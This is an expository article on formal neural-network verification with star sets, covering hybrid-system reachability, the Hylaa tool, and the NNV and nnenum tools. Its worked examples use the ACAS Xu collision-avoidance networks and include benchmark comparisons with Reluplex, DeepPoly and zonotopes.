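# NNV and nnenum: verifying neural networks with star sets

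## Hybrid systems, reachable sets and neural networks

NNV and nnenum are programs for proving what a neural network can and cannot output. The user supplies a trained network, a set of inputs and a set of forbidden outputs, and the program checks whether any of those inputs leads to a forbidden output. The inputs usually fill a continuous range, so a proof has to cover infinitely many of them.

NNV comes from Taylor Johnson's VeriVITAL group at Vanderbilt University. Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020) presented it in *NNV* as a toolbox in Matlab, a language control engineers already use. Stanley Bak developed nnenum, and *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* (Bak, Tran and colleagues, 2020) describes its algorithm. In 2020 Bak was at Stony Brook University and Johnson at Vanderbilt, while Hoang-Dung Tran listed both Vanderbilt and the University of Nebraska.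 All three co-wrote both papers, so the tools are closer to two implementations of a shared idea than to independent projects.

People usually check a neural network by running it on many inputs and examining the outputs. This finds faults, sometimes very efficiently, but it only covers the inputs tried. In *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Chen and Sankaranarayanan give an example with four operating modes in which only 6 of 5,000 random simulations entered one of the modes. They also report more realistic systems where nearly 100 million random simulations missed a safety violation that a more exhaustive method found quite easily. Searching for inputs that cause failures is usually called falsification, while verification means proving that the system meets its specification. As Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning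 and Verification*, failing to find a violation through falsification does not guarantee that none exists.

### Hybrid automata and reachable sets

Both tools use a technique that grew out of work on hybrid systems, in which a physical quantity changes smoothly while software switches between modes. The standard model is the hybrid automaton, which has a finite number of modes and some real-valued variables. Each mode has a differential equation for the variables and a condition that must hold for the system to stay in that mode. Each switch between modes also has a condition, which must hold before the switch can happen.

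In *The Theory of Hybrid Automata*, Henzinger (1996) illustrates this with a thermostat. The only variable is the temperature x, which starts at 20 degrees with the heater off.

- Off: the temperature falls according to dx/dt = −0.1x. The heater may come on once x is below 19, and must come on by the time x reaches 18.
- On: the temperature rises according to dx/dt = 5 − 0.1x. The heater may go off once x is above 21, and must go off by the time x reaches 22.

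Because the heater may come on anywhere between 19 and 18 degrees, even this one starting temperature leads to infinitely many possible histories. The reachable set is the set of all states that occur in any of them. For the thermostat, it is easy to find by hand. Cooling stops at 18 at the latest and heating at 22, so the room can have any temperature from 18 to 22 and no other. This shows, without any simulation, that the room never gets as cold as 17 degrees.

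For larger systems, a computer has to do this work. Maler (2014), in *Algorithmic Verification of Continuous and Hybrid Systems*, compares reachability computation with simulation. A simulation follows one starting state and one sequence of disturbances to the end. Reachability computation takes all the starting states together, finds every state they could reach after one time step under any disturbance, and then moves that whole set forward another step. Each step takes far more computation than a simulation step, but the method has the same effect as running every possible simulation.

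Exact reachable sets usually cannot be computed, however. In *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?*, Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998) proved that the reachability question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it in every case, even for automata whose variables are all clocks, if one of the clocks can pause like a stopwatch. Chen and Sankaranarayanan write in their survey that the problem is undecidable for all but the simplest classes of hybrid system. The reachable set of a linear system can be written as a formula, but, as Maler observes, testing whether a given point satisfies the formula generally amounts to solving the original problem again. To be useful, a description of a set must be something a computer can store, move forward in time and compare with other sets.

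So most methods compute an over-approximation, a larger and simpler set that is guaranteed to contain the reachable set. Althoff, Frehse and Girard (2021) explain in *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis* that this is enough to prove safety, because if the larger set contains no unsafe state, the system cannot enter one. If the larger set does contain unsafe states, the system may still be safe, because it may never reach them.

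A verification method is sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it eventually gives a definite answer to every question. Over-approximation is sound but not complete. In exact mode, NNV, the tool by Tran and colleagues, returns "safe" or "unsafe", with counterexamples if unsafe. In over-approximate mode it returns "safe" or "uncertain". After an "uncertain" result, it simulates the system on sample inputs to look for a real violation, and returns "unknown" if it finds none.

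A method proven sound on paper can also be unsound as a running program, because most numerical software rounds its numbers. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) used rounded arithmetic for speed in *Reluplex*, a rival verification method from Stanford. They added safeguards against accumulated error but acknowledged that these did not guarantee soundness.

### Neural networks and the verification problem

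A feedforward neural network is a much tamer object than a hybrid system. It has a fixed number of layers, the data pass through each of them once, and then the computation is over. If y₀ is the input vector, layer i takes the output yᵢ₋₁ of the layer before it and computes

zᵢ = Wᵢ yᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ  and then  yᵢ = ReLU(zᵢ),

where the matrix Wᵢ (the weights) and the vector bᵢ (the biases) are numbers that training has fixed. ReLU, the rectified linear unit, works on each entry separately: it keeps a positive number and replaces a negative one by zero, so ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). Each entry of yᵢ is the output of one neuron. Reachability carries over directly, with layers in place of time steps. One feeds in a set of inputs, computes the set of all possible values after the first layer, and continues to the last.

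Bak and colleagues state the verification problem as follows. Given a network NN, a set of inputs I and a set of unsafe outputs U, let Range(NN, I) be the set of all outputs that NN produces from inputs in I. The network is safe if

Range(NN, I) ∩ U = ∅,

that is, if no possible output is an unsafe one. Linear inequalities define both I and U. If the network is unsafe, one would also like to see an input that proves it.

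A simple example is a network with one input x and two hidden neurons, which compute max(x, 0) and max(−x, 0). The output is their sum, which equals the absolute value of x. For inputs from −1 to 2, the true range of outputs is 0 to 2. A crude analysis might bound each neuron separately, with the first between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, and conclude that the output lies between 0 and 3. This is sound, but if outputs above 2.5 are unsafe, the analysis can only return "unknown". An exact analysis splits the inputs at zero. Only the first neuron is active for positive inputs and only the second for negative inputs, so the network is linear on each side and its range is easy to compute.

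Each such combination of on and off states is a path through the network. A network with N neurons can have up to 2ᴺ paths, because each neuron whose input might be either positive or negative can double the number. In the example, four combinations are conceivable, but only two occur, except at the single point x = 0. Exact analysis depends on the number of paths being far below the upper limit, which Bak and colleagues note is true in many practical cases.

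How hard is the problem in general? Katz and colleagues showed that the question "does a bad input exist?" is NP-complete for ReLU networks. A problem belongs to the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in that class: a fast algorithm for any one of them would give fast algorithms for all, and nobody has found one. The proof translates a famous NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a network. 3-SAT asks whether one can set a list of true-or-false variables so that every clause in a formula holds, where a clause is a statement such as "q₁ or q₂ or q₃". Write 1 for true and 0 for false. Then

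1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

equals 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 if none is, and a single ReLU neuron is enough to compute it. Add up the results for all n clauses, and the formula has a solution exactly when the network can output n. Anyone with a verifier that was always fast could therefore solve 3-SAT fast.

The original proof had two gaps. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, pointed out that because inputs are real numbers, Katz and colleagues needed to show that a bad input, if one exists, can be short enough to write down and check quickly, and they had not. The construction meant to confine the inputs to values near 0 and 1 also allowed other solutions. Sälzer and Lange did not doubt the result and repaired both steps. For the first, they guess which side of zero each ReLU neuron is on, which leaves only linear equations and inequalities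 that can be solved quickly. They also showed that the problem stays hard for networks with only one hidden layer and one output, so restricting it to simple architectures does not help.

Unless P = NP, no complete method can be fast on every network, though a particular network may still be easy to verify. Sälzer and Lange prove that the time needed grows only polynomially if the number of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed bound. A neuron whose sign never changes over the chosen inputs behaves like a linear one and adds no difficulty, so two questions about the same network can take vastly different amounts of time. Bak and colleagues mention theoretically complete tools that run for days on small networks without a result.

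### Polytopes, zonotopes and linear programs

The obvious way for the program to store a set is as a polytope, the many-dimensional version of a polygon. The points that satisfy a linear inequality such as a · x ≤ b form a half-space, and a polytope is a bounded intersection of half-spaces. The program can store a polytope as a list of inequalities or as a list of corners. These lists can differ greatly in length, since a cube in n dimensions needs 2n inequalities but has 2ⁿ corners. Inequalities make it easy to cut the polytope with another half-space, as ReLU requires, while corners make it easy to multiply the polytope by a weight matrix. The known algorithms for converting between the two lists take exponential time in the worst case.

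A zonotope avoids the conversion. It consists of all points

c + α₁g₁ + α₂g₂ + … + αₚgₚ, with every weight αⱼ between −1 and 1,

where c is the centre and the vectors gⱼ are its generators. To push a zonotope through the linear part of a layer, one multiplies the centre and the generators by the weight matrix and adds the bias to the centre. Finding its furthest point in a given direction is just as cheap, since each weight can go to −1 or 1 independently of the others. The price is a lack of flexibility. Every zonotope is symmetric about its centre, so it cannot be a triangle, and if one cuts a zonotope in two at the point where a neuron switches off, the pieces are in general not zonotopes. Both NNV and nnenum rely on star sets, which remove this restriction by allowing any linear constraints on the weights.

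With such constraints, finding the furthest point means solving a linear program, which maximises a linear function subject to linear inequalities. Well-established algorithms do this in polynomial time. A verifier solves linear programs constantly, because to check whether a neuron can receive a positive value, it maximises the neuron's input over the current set and looks at the sign. Each program is quick to solve, but large numbers of them take a long time, so much of the engineering in both tools goes into solving fewer.

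### The ACAS Xu networks

No exact method can do well on every problem, so researchers compare their tools on shared test problems, most often the neural networks built for ACAS Xu. This collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft advises the aircraft to turn when another comes too close. Its designers computed the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a table of about 2 GB. That is a lot of memory for certified avionics hardware, so researchers trained neural networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 MB. The networks do not match the table perfectly, so someone has to check that their advice is still sensible. Katz and colleagues describe the networks as an early prototype and mention that earlier certification work tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, which is not enough to rule out faults between the tested points.

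There are 45 networks. Two quantities select which of them applies: the previous advisory, with five possible values, and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, in nine steps from 0 to 100 seconds. The selected network then receives five inputs:

- the distance to the intruder
- the direction in which the intruder lies
- the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own
- the aircraft's own speed
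- the intruder's speed

The network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons each, 300 in all, so there are at most 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, paths. Its five outputs are scores for five advisories, and it recommends the one with the lowest score. The advisories are clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second.

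Katz and colleagues wrote down ten properties that the networks should have. Under Property 3, the network must not advise "clear of conflict" if the intruder is straight ahead and coming towards the aircraft. The intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of dead ahead, the two headings are nearly opposite, and the speeds are at least 980 and 960 feet per second. These ranges form the input set I, a five-dimensional box. The unsafe set U, defined by four linear inequalities, contains all outputs in which "clear of conflict" has the lowest score. At such speeds the aircraft would close the horizontal gap in less than a second, so the property tests the network's consistency more than its ability to prevent a real collision.

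Property 4 requires the same when the intruder is ahead and flying away, but more slowly than the aircraft behind it. For a distant, much slower intruder, Property 1 requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a threshold, and Property 2 requires that it never be the worst of the five. Katz and colleagues applied these four properties to most or all of the networks, and later studies applied them to all 45, which gives the 180 test cases that recur in the literature. Properties 5 to 10 each apply to one network and one region of inputs. One of them, for example, requires the network to advise "strong right" when a nearby intruder approaches from the left.

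All ten statements concern a single piece of advice. None establishes that an aircraft that follows the advice, turn after turn, will miss the intruder, a question Katz and colleagues left for future work.

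## Hylaa and the origin of the star set

The star set is older than NNV and nnenum, and it had nothing to do with neural networks at first. It comes from attempts to verify linear systems, in which the state x, a list of n numbers, changes according to

dx/dt = Ax + b

for a fixed matrix A and a fixed vector b. Engineers use models of this form for circuits, vibrating structures and the flow of heat, sometimes with thousands of variables. Simulating such a system from one starting state is cheap, but the possible starting states usually fill a whole region. Some earlier methods therefore followed every corner of the region, but the number of corners grows exponentially with n. Others simulated from many points and drew an envelope around each run, wide enough to contain all the neighbouring runs. The closer the system comes to an unsafe state, the narrower the envelopes have to be and the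 more runs this takes.

Duggirala and Viswanathan (2016), in *Parsimonious, Simulation based Verification of Linear Systems*, showed that n + 1 simulations are enough.

### Superposition

Their method depends on superposition, a property of every linear system. Let ξ(x, t) be the state that the system reaches at time t if it starts at x. Then for any centre x₀, any vectors v₁ to vₘ and any weights α₁ to αₘ,

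ξ(x₀ + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ, t) = ξ(x₀, t) + α₁v₁′ + … + αₘvₘ′,

where vⱼ′ = ξ(x₀ + vⱼ, t) − ξ(x₀, t). One simulation from the centre gives the first term, and one simulation from each x₀ + vⱼ gives vⱼ′. Every other trajectory is then a weighted sum of results already in hand.

Duggirala and Viswanathan illustrate this with a car that accelerates at a constant rate of 2. It starts at position 3 with speed 3, and at time 2 it is at position 13 with speed 7. If it starts one unit further ahead, it ends at position 14 with speed 7. If it starts one unit faster, it ends at position 15 with speed 8. These three runs determine all the others, so a car that starts α₁ further ahead and α₂ faster ends at position 13 + α₁ + 2α₂ with speed 7 + α₂. The same three runs are enough whether the uncertain starting states form a square or a disc, since the shape only affects which values α₁ and α₂ can take.

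On a helicopter model with 28 variables, the method took 4.8 seconds, while SpaceEx, then a leading tool for linear systems, took about two minutes. Duggirala and Viswanathan say the method is generally faster by an order of magnitude or more, although in their own timings for a series of water tanks it was only about five times faster. To account for numerical error, they used simulations that return small regions certain to contain the true state. They proved that, with suitably scaled weights, enlarging the final set by three times the diameter of the largest region covers the error.

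### The star set and its three operations

A generalized star set, or star for short, is a triple ⟨c, V, P⟩. The centre c is a point in n dimensions, V is a list of basis vectors v₁ to vₘ, and the predicate P is a condition on the weights. The star represents the set

{ c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ : P(α₁, …, αₘ) is true }.

In the original definition, P could be any condition, so a star could be a disc or even a non-convex shape. Hylaa and the neural network tools use only linear constraints, Cα ≤ d, where α is the vector of weights. Every bounded polytope is a star of this kind. Each point of the star is c + Vα, where V also stands for the matrix whose columns are the basis vectors. This form makes three operations simple.

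- Affine map: applying x ↦ Wx + b to every point gives the star ⟨Wc + b, WV, P⟩. The predicate does not change.
- Intersection with a half-space: the points with h · x ≤ g are those whose weights satisfy (hᵀV)α ≤ g − h · c. This adds one constraint to P and leaves c and V alone.
- Maximum and emptiness: the largest value of w · x over the star is w · c plus the maximum of (wᵀV)α subject to Cα ≤ d, which is a linear program. The star is empty if no α satisfies Cα ≤ d, and a linear programming solver detects this too.

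Take a system with two variables that moves in steps, multiplying its state each time by

A = [[0.9, 0.2], [−0.2, 0.9]].

The starting set is a small square with centre (1, 0), basis vectors (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1), and weights α₁ and α₂ between −1 and 1. After one step the centre is (0.9, −0.2) and the basis vectors are (0.09, −0.02) and (0.02, 0.09). The first coordinate, x₁, is therefore 0.9 + 0.09α₁ + 0.02α₂. Its maximum is 1.01, when both weights are 1. If states with x₁ ≥ 1.05 are unsafe, the system is safe at this step, because no permitted weights satisfy 0.09α₁ + 0.02α₂ ≥ 0.15.

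Now suppose that only states with x₂ ≥ −0.2 continue. The second coordinate is −0.2 − 0.02α₁ + 0.09α₂, so the condition becomes

0.09α₂ ≥ 0.02α₁.

The cut adds only this inequality to the predicate, but the two weights are no longer independent. Before the cut, the smallest first coordinate was 0.79, with both weights at −1. That combination violates the new constraint, so the linear program now finds a minimum of about 0.806, at α₁ = −1 and α₂ = −2/9. The next step multiplies the centre and the basis vectors by A again and leaves the constraint unchanged.

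The set left after this cut is no longer a zonotope, because it has four sides, two of them parallel but of different lengths. Enclosing it in a larger zonotope would make the analysis inexact.

Polytopes stored as inequalities are instead hard to map. If the matrix W has an inverse, each inequality can be rewritten in the new coordinates, but the weight matrices of a network often have none. The first layer of an ACAS Xu network turns 5 numbers into 50, and switching a neuron off flattens the set in one direction. Bak and colleagues note that there is no known efficient way to apply general maps to such polytopes in high dimensions. A star's existing constraints don't need rewriting, because they apply to the weights on its basis vectors and not to the coordinates.

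The weights also make it easy to find a starting state that leads to a violation. If a point in the final set is unsafe, applying its weights to the original centre and basis vectors gives such a state.

### Hylaa

Stanley Bak, then at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, and Parasara Sridhar Duggirala built a tool around this idea and presented it in *HyLAA* (2017). Hylaa, short for Hybrid Linear Automata Analyzer, handles hybrid automata whose modes all have linear dynamics. If part of a star leaves the region in which the current mode applies, Hylaa cuts that part off by adding a constraint, as in the example above. It solves a linear program to check whether a switch to another mode is possible.

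Switches between modes can make the number of stars grow very quickly. If a switch is possible at twenty successive time steps, it produces twenty stars in the next mode, and each of these may produce many more. Hylaa merges such stars into one larger star, which generally also contains states that the system cannot reach. When a merged star meets the condition for another switch, Hylaa looks for an actual simulation that meets it too. If it finds none, it splits the merged star in two and resumes the analysis.

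Hylaa computes what Bak and Duggirala call simulation-equivalent reachability, the set of all states that a simulation with a fixed time step could visit from any starting state and under any permitted choice of switches. Hylaa reports "safe" if and only if all these simulations are safe, and otherwise returns one that fails. This guarantee is weaker than that of ordinary reachability because Hylaa does not check what happens between time steps. It also treats the computer's arithmetic and the underlying simulations as exact, dropping the error bounds of the 2016 method. Bak and Duggirala defend assuming exactness by arguing that engineers already rely on ordinary simulations when they design such systems.

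Hylaa can miss a violation that occurs between time steps. Bak and Duggirala (2017), in *Direct Verification of Linear Systems with over 10000 Dimensions*, ran Hylaa on nine large models and tightened or loosened the safety limits so that each had a safe and an unsafe version. With a time step of 0.1, Hylaa reported the unsafe version of a 50-variable building model as safe. The violation occurs at about time 0.07, before the end of the first step, and Hylaa found it with a step of 0.01.

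The same study also shows that sampling can miss violations. The people who proposed the models chose the safety limits after running a finite number of simulations. For a model of a beam with 350 variables, Hylaa found a previously unknown trajectory that crosses the original limit at about time 16. Because 49 of the variables start with uncertain values, simulating from every corner of the starting region would take 2⁴⁹ runs, or between 9 and 18 million years on Bak and Duggirala's computer.

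### Systems with up to a billion variables

Bak and Duggirala combined many copies of the 28-variable helicopter in a single model to test how large a system Hylaa could analyse. Hylaa analysed 13 helicopters, or 365 variables including time, in under a minute and 38 helicopters, or 1,065 variables, in under 20 minutes. The largest of the nine models, a circuit with nearly 11,000 variables, took 24 hours at the finest time step.

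A year later the circuit took 3.4 seconds. Bak (2018), in *Numerical Verification of 10000-dimensional Linear Systems 10000x Faster*, explains that the earlier version ran one simulation for every variable, although the circuit's safety condition involves only two of them. Bak therefore simulated a modified system, with the matrix A transposed, in which a single run shows how strongly one output depends on every starting variable, so two runs replaced almost 11,000. In general, the number of runs is the number of outputs or the number of independent uncertainties in the starting state, whichever is smaller. A second improvement sped up each run when A consists mostly of zeros, by approximating the trajectory within the small space spanned by v, Av, A²v and so on, where v is the starting vector.

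Bak, Tran and Johnson (2018), in *Numerical Verification of Affine Systems with up to a Billion Dimensions*, applied the same method to much larger systems. They analysed a system of 2.7 million helicopters, with 76 million variables, in 79 minutes. The earlier version of Hylaa ran out of memory beyond 79 helicopters on the same machine, and SpaceEx crashed beyond 20.

Their largest system describes heat spreading through a block after one region has warmed up. They divided the block into a grid with 1,000 points along each side, which makes a billion variables, and computed the highest temperature the centre could reach. Their figures for the running time range from 13.5 to about 30 hours. The fine grid was worthwhile because with only ten points along each side, the computed peak was more than three times as high.

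These sizes are a poor guide to linear systems in general, because the method exploits the heat problem's single uncertain quantity, single output and symmetric matrix made up almost entirely of zeros. The results are also numerical, so there is what Bak calls a small chance that rounding hides a violation.

### From linear systems to ReLU layers

By then the two groups had known each other's work for years. Bak and Johnson had published HyST with Sergiy Bogomolov in 2015. HyST translates hybrid automata between verification tools, and Hylaa used it to import models. The nine large models came from Tran, Luan Viet Nguyen and Johnson. With Weiming Xiang, these three had also tried another way to verify large linear systems, by replacing the system with a smaller one and bounding the difference between the two.

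A ReLU layer resembles a hybrid system. It applies a linear map, and then each neuron switches on or off according to the sign of its input. In the example above, suppose A is the weight matrix of a layer and the second neuron has a bias of 0.2. Its input is then −0.02α₁ + 0.09α₂, so it is on exactly when 0.09α₂ ≥ 0.02α₁, which is the same constraint that the cut produced. The values of α₁ and α₂ that violate this constraint define a second star, in which the neuron outputs zero.

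Data pass through each layer of a neural network only once, so an exact analysis always terminates and has no equivalent of the unchecked gaps between Hylaa's time steps. It is still subject to rounding errors.

Before adopting stars, the Vanderbilt group stored sets as polytopes defined by inequalities, in *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* (Xiang, Tran and Johnson, 2017). For every polytope that enters a layer of n neurons, their algorithm considers all 2ⁿ combinations of on and off neurons, finds the part of the polytope that belongs to each, discards the empty parts and maps the rest through the layer. The result is exact, but the algorithm has to map every remaining part, which is difficult with polytopes in this form.

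Xiang and colleagues tried the method on a small network with random weights, three inputs, two outputs and seven hidden layers of seven neurons each. With 49 neurons, there could have been up to 2⁴⁹ pieces, or about 560 trillion, but the number grew only from 20 after the first layer to 1,250 at the end. Even so, the computation took more than 20 minutes on a laptop, or nearly 12 minutes on four processor cores. As a check, they computed the outputs for 8,000 inputs on a regular grid, and all of the outputs lay inside the set.

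In 2019, Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues replaced the polytopes with stars in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*. They took the definition of a star from Bak and Duggirala's work on linear systems and applied it one neuron at a time, splitting a star only where the sign of the neuron's input is uncertain. On the ACAS Xu networks, this was on average more than 70 times faster than the group's own polytope method. The true factor is probably higher, because the polytope method hit its one-hour limit in several cases and Tran and colleagues counted those runs as one hour. The star method is faster mainly because stars take less computation to map and cut than polytopes do; the number of paths through the network stays the same.

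## Star sets on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks

In a 2019 paper, Tran and colleagues introduced two algorithms for applying stars to neural networks. The exact algorithm computes the reachable set as a collection of stars, which can become very large. The over-approximate algorithm keeps a single star throughout, which may contain outputs that the network cannot produce. They tested both on the ACAS Xu networks and compared them with Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues had tested on the same networks two years earlier.

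### The exact algorithm

The algorithm starts from a star ⟨c, V, P⟩ that contains all the inputs of interest. For an ACAS Xu network this is a box with five weights, one for each input. In a layer with weight matrix W and bias b, the algorithm does the following:

1. It maps the star to ⟨Wc + b, WV, P⟩.
2. For each neuron, it finds the smallest value l and the largest value u that the neuron's input z can take over the star, by solving two linear programs.
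3. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is on everywhere and the star stays as it is. If u ≤ 0, the neuron is off everywhere, so the algorithm sets its coordinate to zero in the centre and in every basis vector.
4. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable, and the algorithm cuts the star in two at z = 0. It leaves the positive half alone and sets the neuron's coordinate to zero in the negative half.

The algorithm goes through the neurons one by one, applying steps 3 and 4 to every star produced so far, and then passes all the stars to the next layer. Since the stars do not affect each other, different processor cores can work on different stars.

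Take a small network with two inputs between −1 and 1 and the output

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

The starting star has its centre at (0, 0) and basis vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the weights α₁ and α₂ are the two inputs. The layer turns the basis vectors into (1, 1) and (1, −1), which gives z₁ = α₁ + α₂ and z₂ = α₁ − α₂. Both can lie anywhere from −2 to 2, so both neurons are unstable. Cutting at z₁ = 0 makes two stars, and cutting each of these at z₂ = 0 makes four.

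| First neuron | Second neuron | Constraints added | Output y | Range of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | α₁ + α₂ ≥ 0, α₁ − α₂ ≥ 0 | 2α₁ | 0 to 2 |
| on | off | α₁ + α₂ ≥ 0, α₁ − α₂ ≤ 0 | α₁ + α₂ | 0 to 2 |
| off | on | α₁ + α₂ ≤ 0, α₁ − α₂ ≥ 0 | α₁ − α₂ | 0 to 2 |
| off | off | α₁ + α₂ ≤ 0, α₁ − α₂ ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network can therefore output anything from 0 to 2 and nothing else.

### The number of stars

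In the worst case, the algorithm produces one star for each of the 2ᴺ conceivable paths through a network with N neurons. Each star stays manageable, however, because Tran and colleagues prove that it gains at most one constraint per neuron and no new variables. For an ACAS Xu network, every linear program has only five variables and at most a few hundred constraints.

The actual number of stars is usually far below 2ᴺ, partly because many neurons keep the same sign over the whole input box and cause no split. Geometry also limits the number. Three straight lines cut a plane into at most seven pieces, although there are eight possible combinations of sides. Similarly, each neuron in the first layer of an ACAS Xu network switches along a flat cut through the five-dimensional input box, and 50 such cuts make at most 2,369,936 pieces, compared with about 10¹⁵ on and off combinations for 50 neurons.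 Later layers cut these pieces further, but the same limit applies to each piece in each layer.

In their 2020 paper on the NNV tool, Tran and colleagues list what appears to be the number of stars in each network's output. For Property 3, which forbids "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close ahead and approaching, the counts range from 88 to 70,631. The network with 88 took 1.8 seconds to analyze, and the one with 70,631 took almost seven minutes.

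### Finding every unsafe input

As with linear systems, an output star has the same weights as the input star. To find the inputs that cause a violation, one adds the unsafe set's inequalities to each output star's predicate and discards the stars that become empty. The remaining predicates, applied to the input star's centre and basis vectors, describe every unsafe input in the box.

Suppose that outputs of 1.5 or more are unsafe in the small example. The star with both neurons off contains no unsafe outputs. The other three contain unsafe outputs when 2α₁ ≥ 1.5, α₁ + α₂ ≥ 1.5 and α₁ − α₂ ≥ 1.5 respectively. Together with the constraints in the table, these inequalities define three regions along one side of the input square, covering about 14% of the square in total.

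Tran and colleagues demonstrated this on the network N₂,₈, where the first index stands for the previous advisory and the second for the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. The network satisfies the property they had checked, so they made up a stricter one that it violates. The stricter property forbids a certain combination of scores for "clear of conflict" and "strong right". Of the 421 stars in the reachable set, 60 contained forbidden outputs, and constructing the full set of unsafe inputs from them took less than a second. Tran and colleagues suggest using such sets to retrain a network. The reachable set can also be reused to check other properties over the same inputs, whereas Reluplex has to start again for each one.

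Finding a single unsafe input is much easier than proving a network safe, and Tran and colleagues note that random simulation is often enough. The algorithm in *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) moves from one linear piece of a network to the next. It identified the networks that violate Properties 3 and 4 after checking one piece each, but for Property 2 it needed 10,000 pieces to identify most of the violating networks. So for Properties 3 and 4, nearly all the work is proving the other networks safe.

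### The over-approximate algorithm

Instead of splitting the star at an unstable neuron, the over-approximate algorithm gives the star a new weight that stands for the neuron's output y. It adds three constraints:

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

On a plot of y against z, the true ReLU function runs from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then up to (u, u). The third constraint keeps y on or below the straight line between the two ends. The three constraints together form a triangle, and the algorithm treats every point in it as possible.

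In *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation Functions* (2023), Antal, Masara and Ábrahám programmed both algorithms independently at RWTH Aachen University. They state that no convex set described by linear constraints can fit the function more tightly. This is true of one neuron with given bounds l and u, but not of several neurons taken together, as the example will show.

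Each layer now produces one star, however many neurons are unstable, but the star grows by up to one weight and three constraints per neuron. An ACAS Xu star that starts with five weights and ten constraints can end with 305 weights and 910 constraints, so the linear programs take longer to solve in later layers. The new weights do not correspond to any input, so if the final star contains an unsafe output, the algorithm cannot work back from it to a set of unsafe inputs.

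In the small example, l = −2 and u = 2 for both neurons. The third constraint limits the first output to 1 + z₁/2 and the second to 1 + z₂/2. Since z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁, the outputs sum to at most 2 + x₁, which is 3 when x₁ = 1. The star therefore gives a range of 0 to 3.

Since a zonotope cannot be a triangle, DeepZ, a zonotope method from ETH Zurich, uses a parallelogram. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) derives its shape by starting with a flat rectangle and tilting the top and bottom edges. The steepest slope at which the parallelogram still covers the whole function is u/(u − l), which is 1/2 here. This gives

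z/2 ≤ y ≤ z/2 + 1.

The parallelogram has twice the area of the triangle and allows y to fall to −1, although a ReLU neuron never outputs a negative number. Adding the two neurons gives a range from x₁ to x₁ + 2, or −1 to 3 overall.

DeepPoly, also from ETH Zurich, uses the same upper line as the star but only one of the two lower limits, for example y ≥ 0. This doesn't change the range in the example, but it would matter if a later neuron subtracted z₁ from the first neuron's output. The true result, ReLU(z₁) − z₁, is never negative, and the star's constraint y ≥ z₁ guarantees this. With y ≥ 0 alone, the result could seem to be as low as −2.

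| Method | What it allows for each neuron | Range of y |
|---|---|---|
| Exact stars | the true function, in two pieces | 0 to 2 |
| Over-approximate star | triangle | 0 to 3 |
| DeepPoly, with y ≥ 0 | larger triangle | 0 to 3 |
| Zonotope | parallelogram | −1 to 3 |
| Intervals | anything from 0 to 2 | 0 to 4 |

If the network must never output more than 2.5, only exact analysis can prove that it is safe.

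The star overshoots because it relaxes each neuron separately. When x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, both neurons receive 1 and should output 1, but each triangle allows 1.5. The smallest convex set that contains every true combination of inputs and outputs would give a maximum of exactly 2. Finding this set requires considering the neurons together, and with many neurons this becomes as hard as the original problem.

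### The 2019 experiments

Tran and colleagues chose 17 cases from the ACAS Xu problems: one network for Property 1, five for Property 3 and eleven for Property 4, which concerns an intruder flying away more slowly than the aircraft behind it. Their paper numbers Properties 3 and 4 as 2 and 3. The network is safe in all 17 cases. They ran the experiments on a rented Amazon machine with 96 cores, using 90 cores for the two exact reachability methods and one for each over-approximate method. They limited Reluplex to 24 hours and their older polytope method to one hour.

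| Method | Property 1 (1 case) | Property 3 (5 cases) | Property 4 (11 cases) | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | 1 | 5 | 11 | 42 to 5,986 |
| Polytopes, 90 cores | 0 | 0 | 10 | 233 to over 3,600 |
| Exact stars, 90 cores | 1 | 5 | 11 | 6 to 1,481 |
| Over-approximate star | 1 | 2 | 11 | 6 to 14 |
| DeepPoly | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 to 6 |
| Zonotope | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0.05 to 0.10 |

The first three columns of numbers give the cases each method proved safe. On average, exact star analysis was 19 times faster than Reluplex and the over-approximate star was 118 times faster. Zonotopes were more than 12,000 times faster because they need no linear programs, but they proved only five of the 17 cases. One of these was the Property 1 case, which zonotopes proved in 0.07 seconds and exact star analysis in almost 25 minutes.

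The factor of 19 mostly reflects the number of cores, because the star method ran on 90 cores and Reluplex, which does not run in parallel, ran on one. Tran and colleagues also varied the number of cores for one case, N₂,₈, where Reluplex took 653 seconds. Exact star analysis took 790 seconds on one core, 80 on ten and 31 on 90. If the other cases scale in the same way, the star method would on average be somewhat slower than Reluplex on a single core. It is still easy to run in parallel, which is an advantage for anyone who has the cores.

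The average also gives a lot of weight to small cases because it is the mean of 17 ratios, which range from 4 to 62. In total, the 17 cases took Reluplex 15,194 seconds and exact star analysis 1,970 seconds, a factor of less than eight. Reluplex's time limit made no difference, since its longest run took about 100 minutes.

For the over-approximate star, comparing one core with one core is fairer. However, the average of 118 includes three cases in which the star method returned "unknown", and without them it falls to about 105. An earlier version of the paper by Tran and colleagues listed two of these cases as safe, with the same running times.

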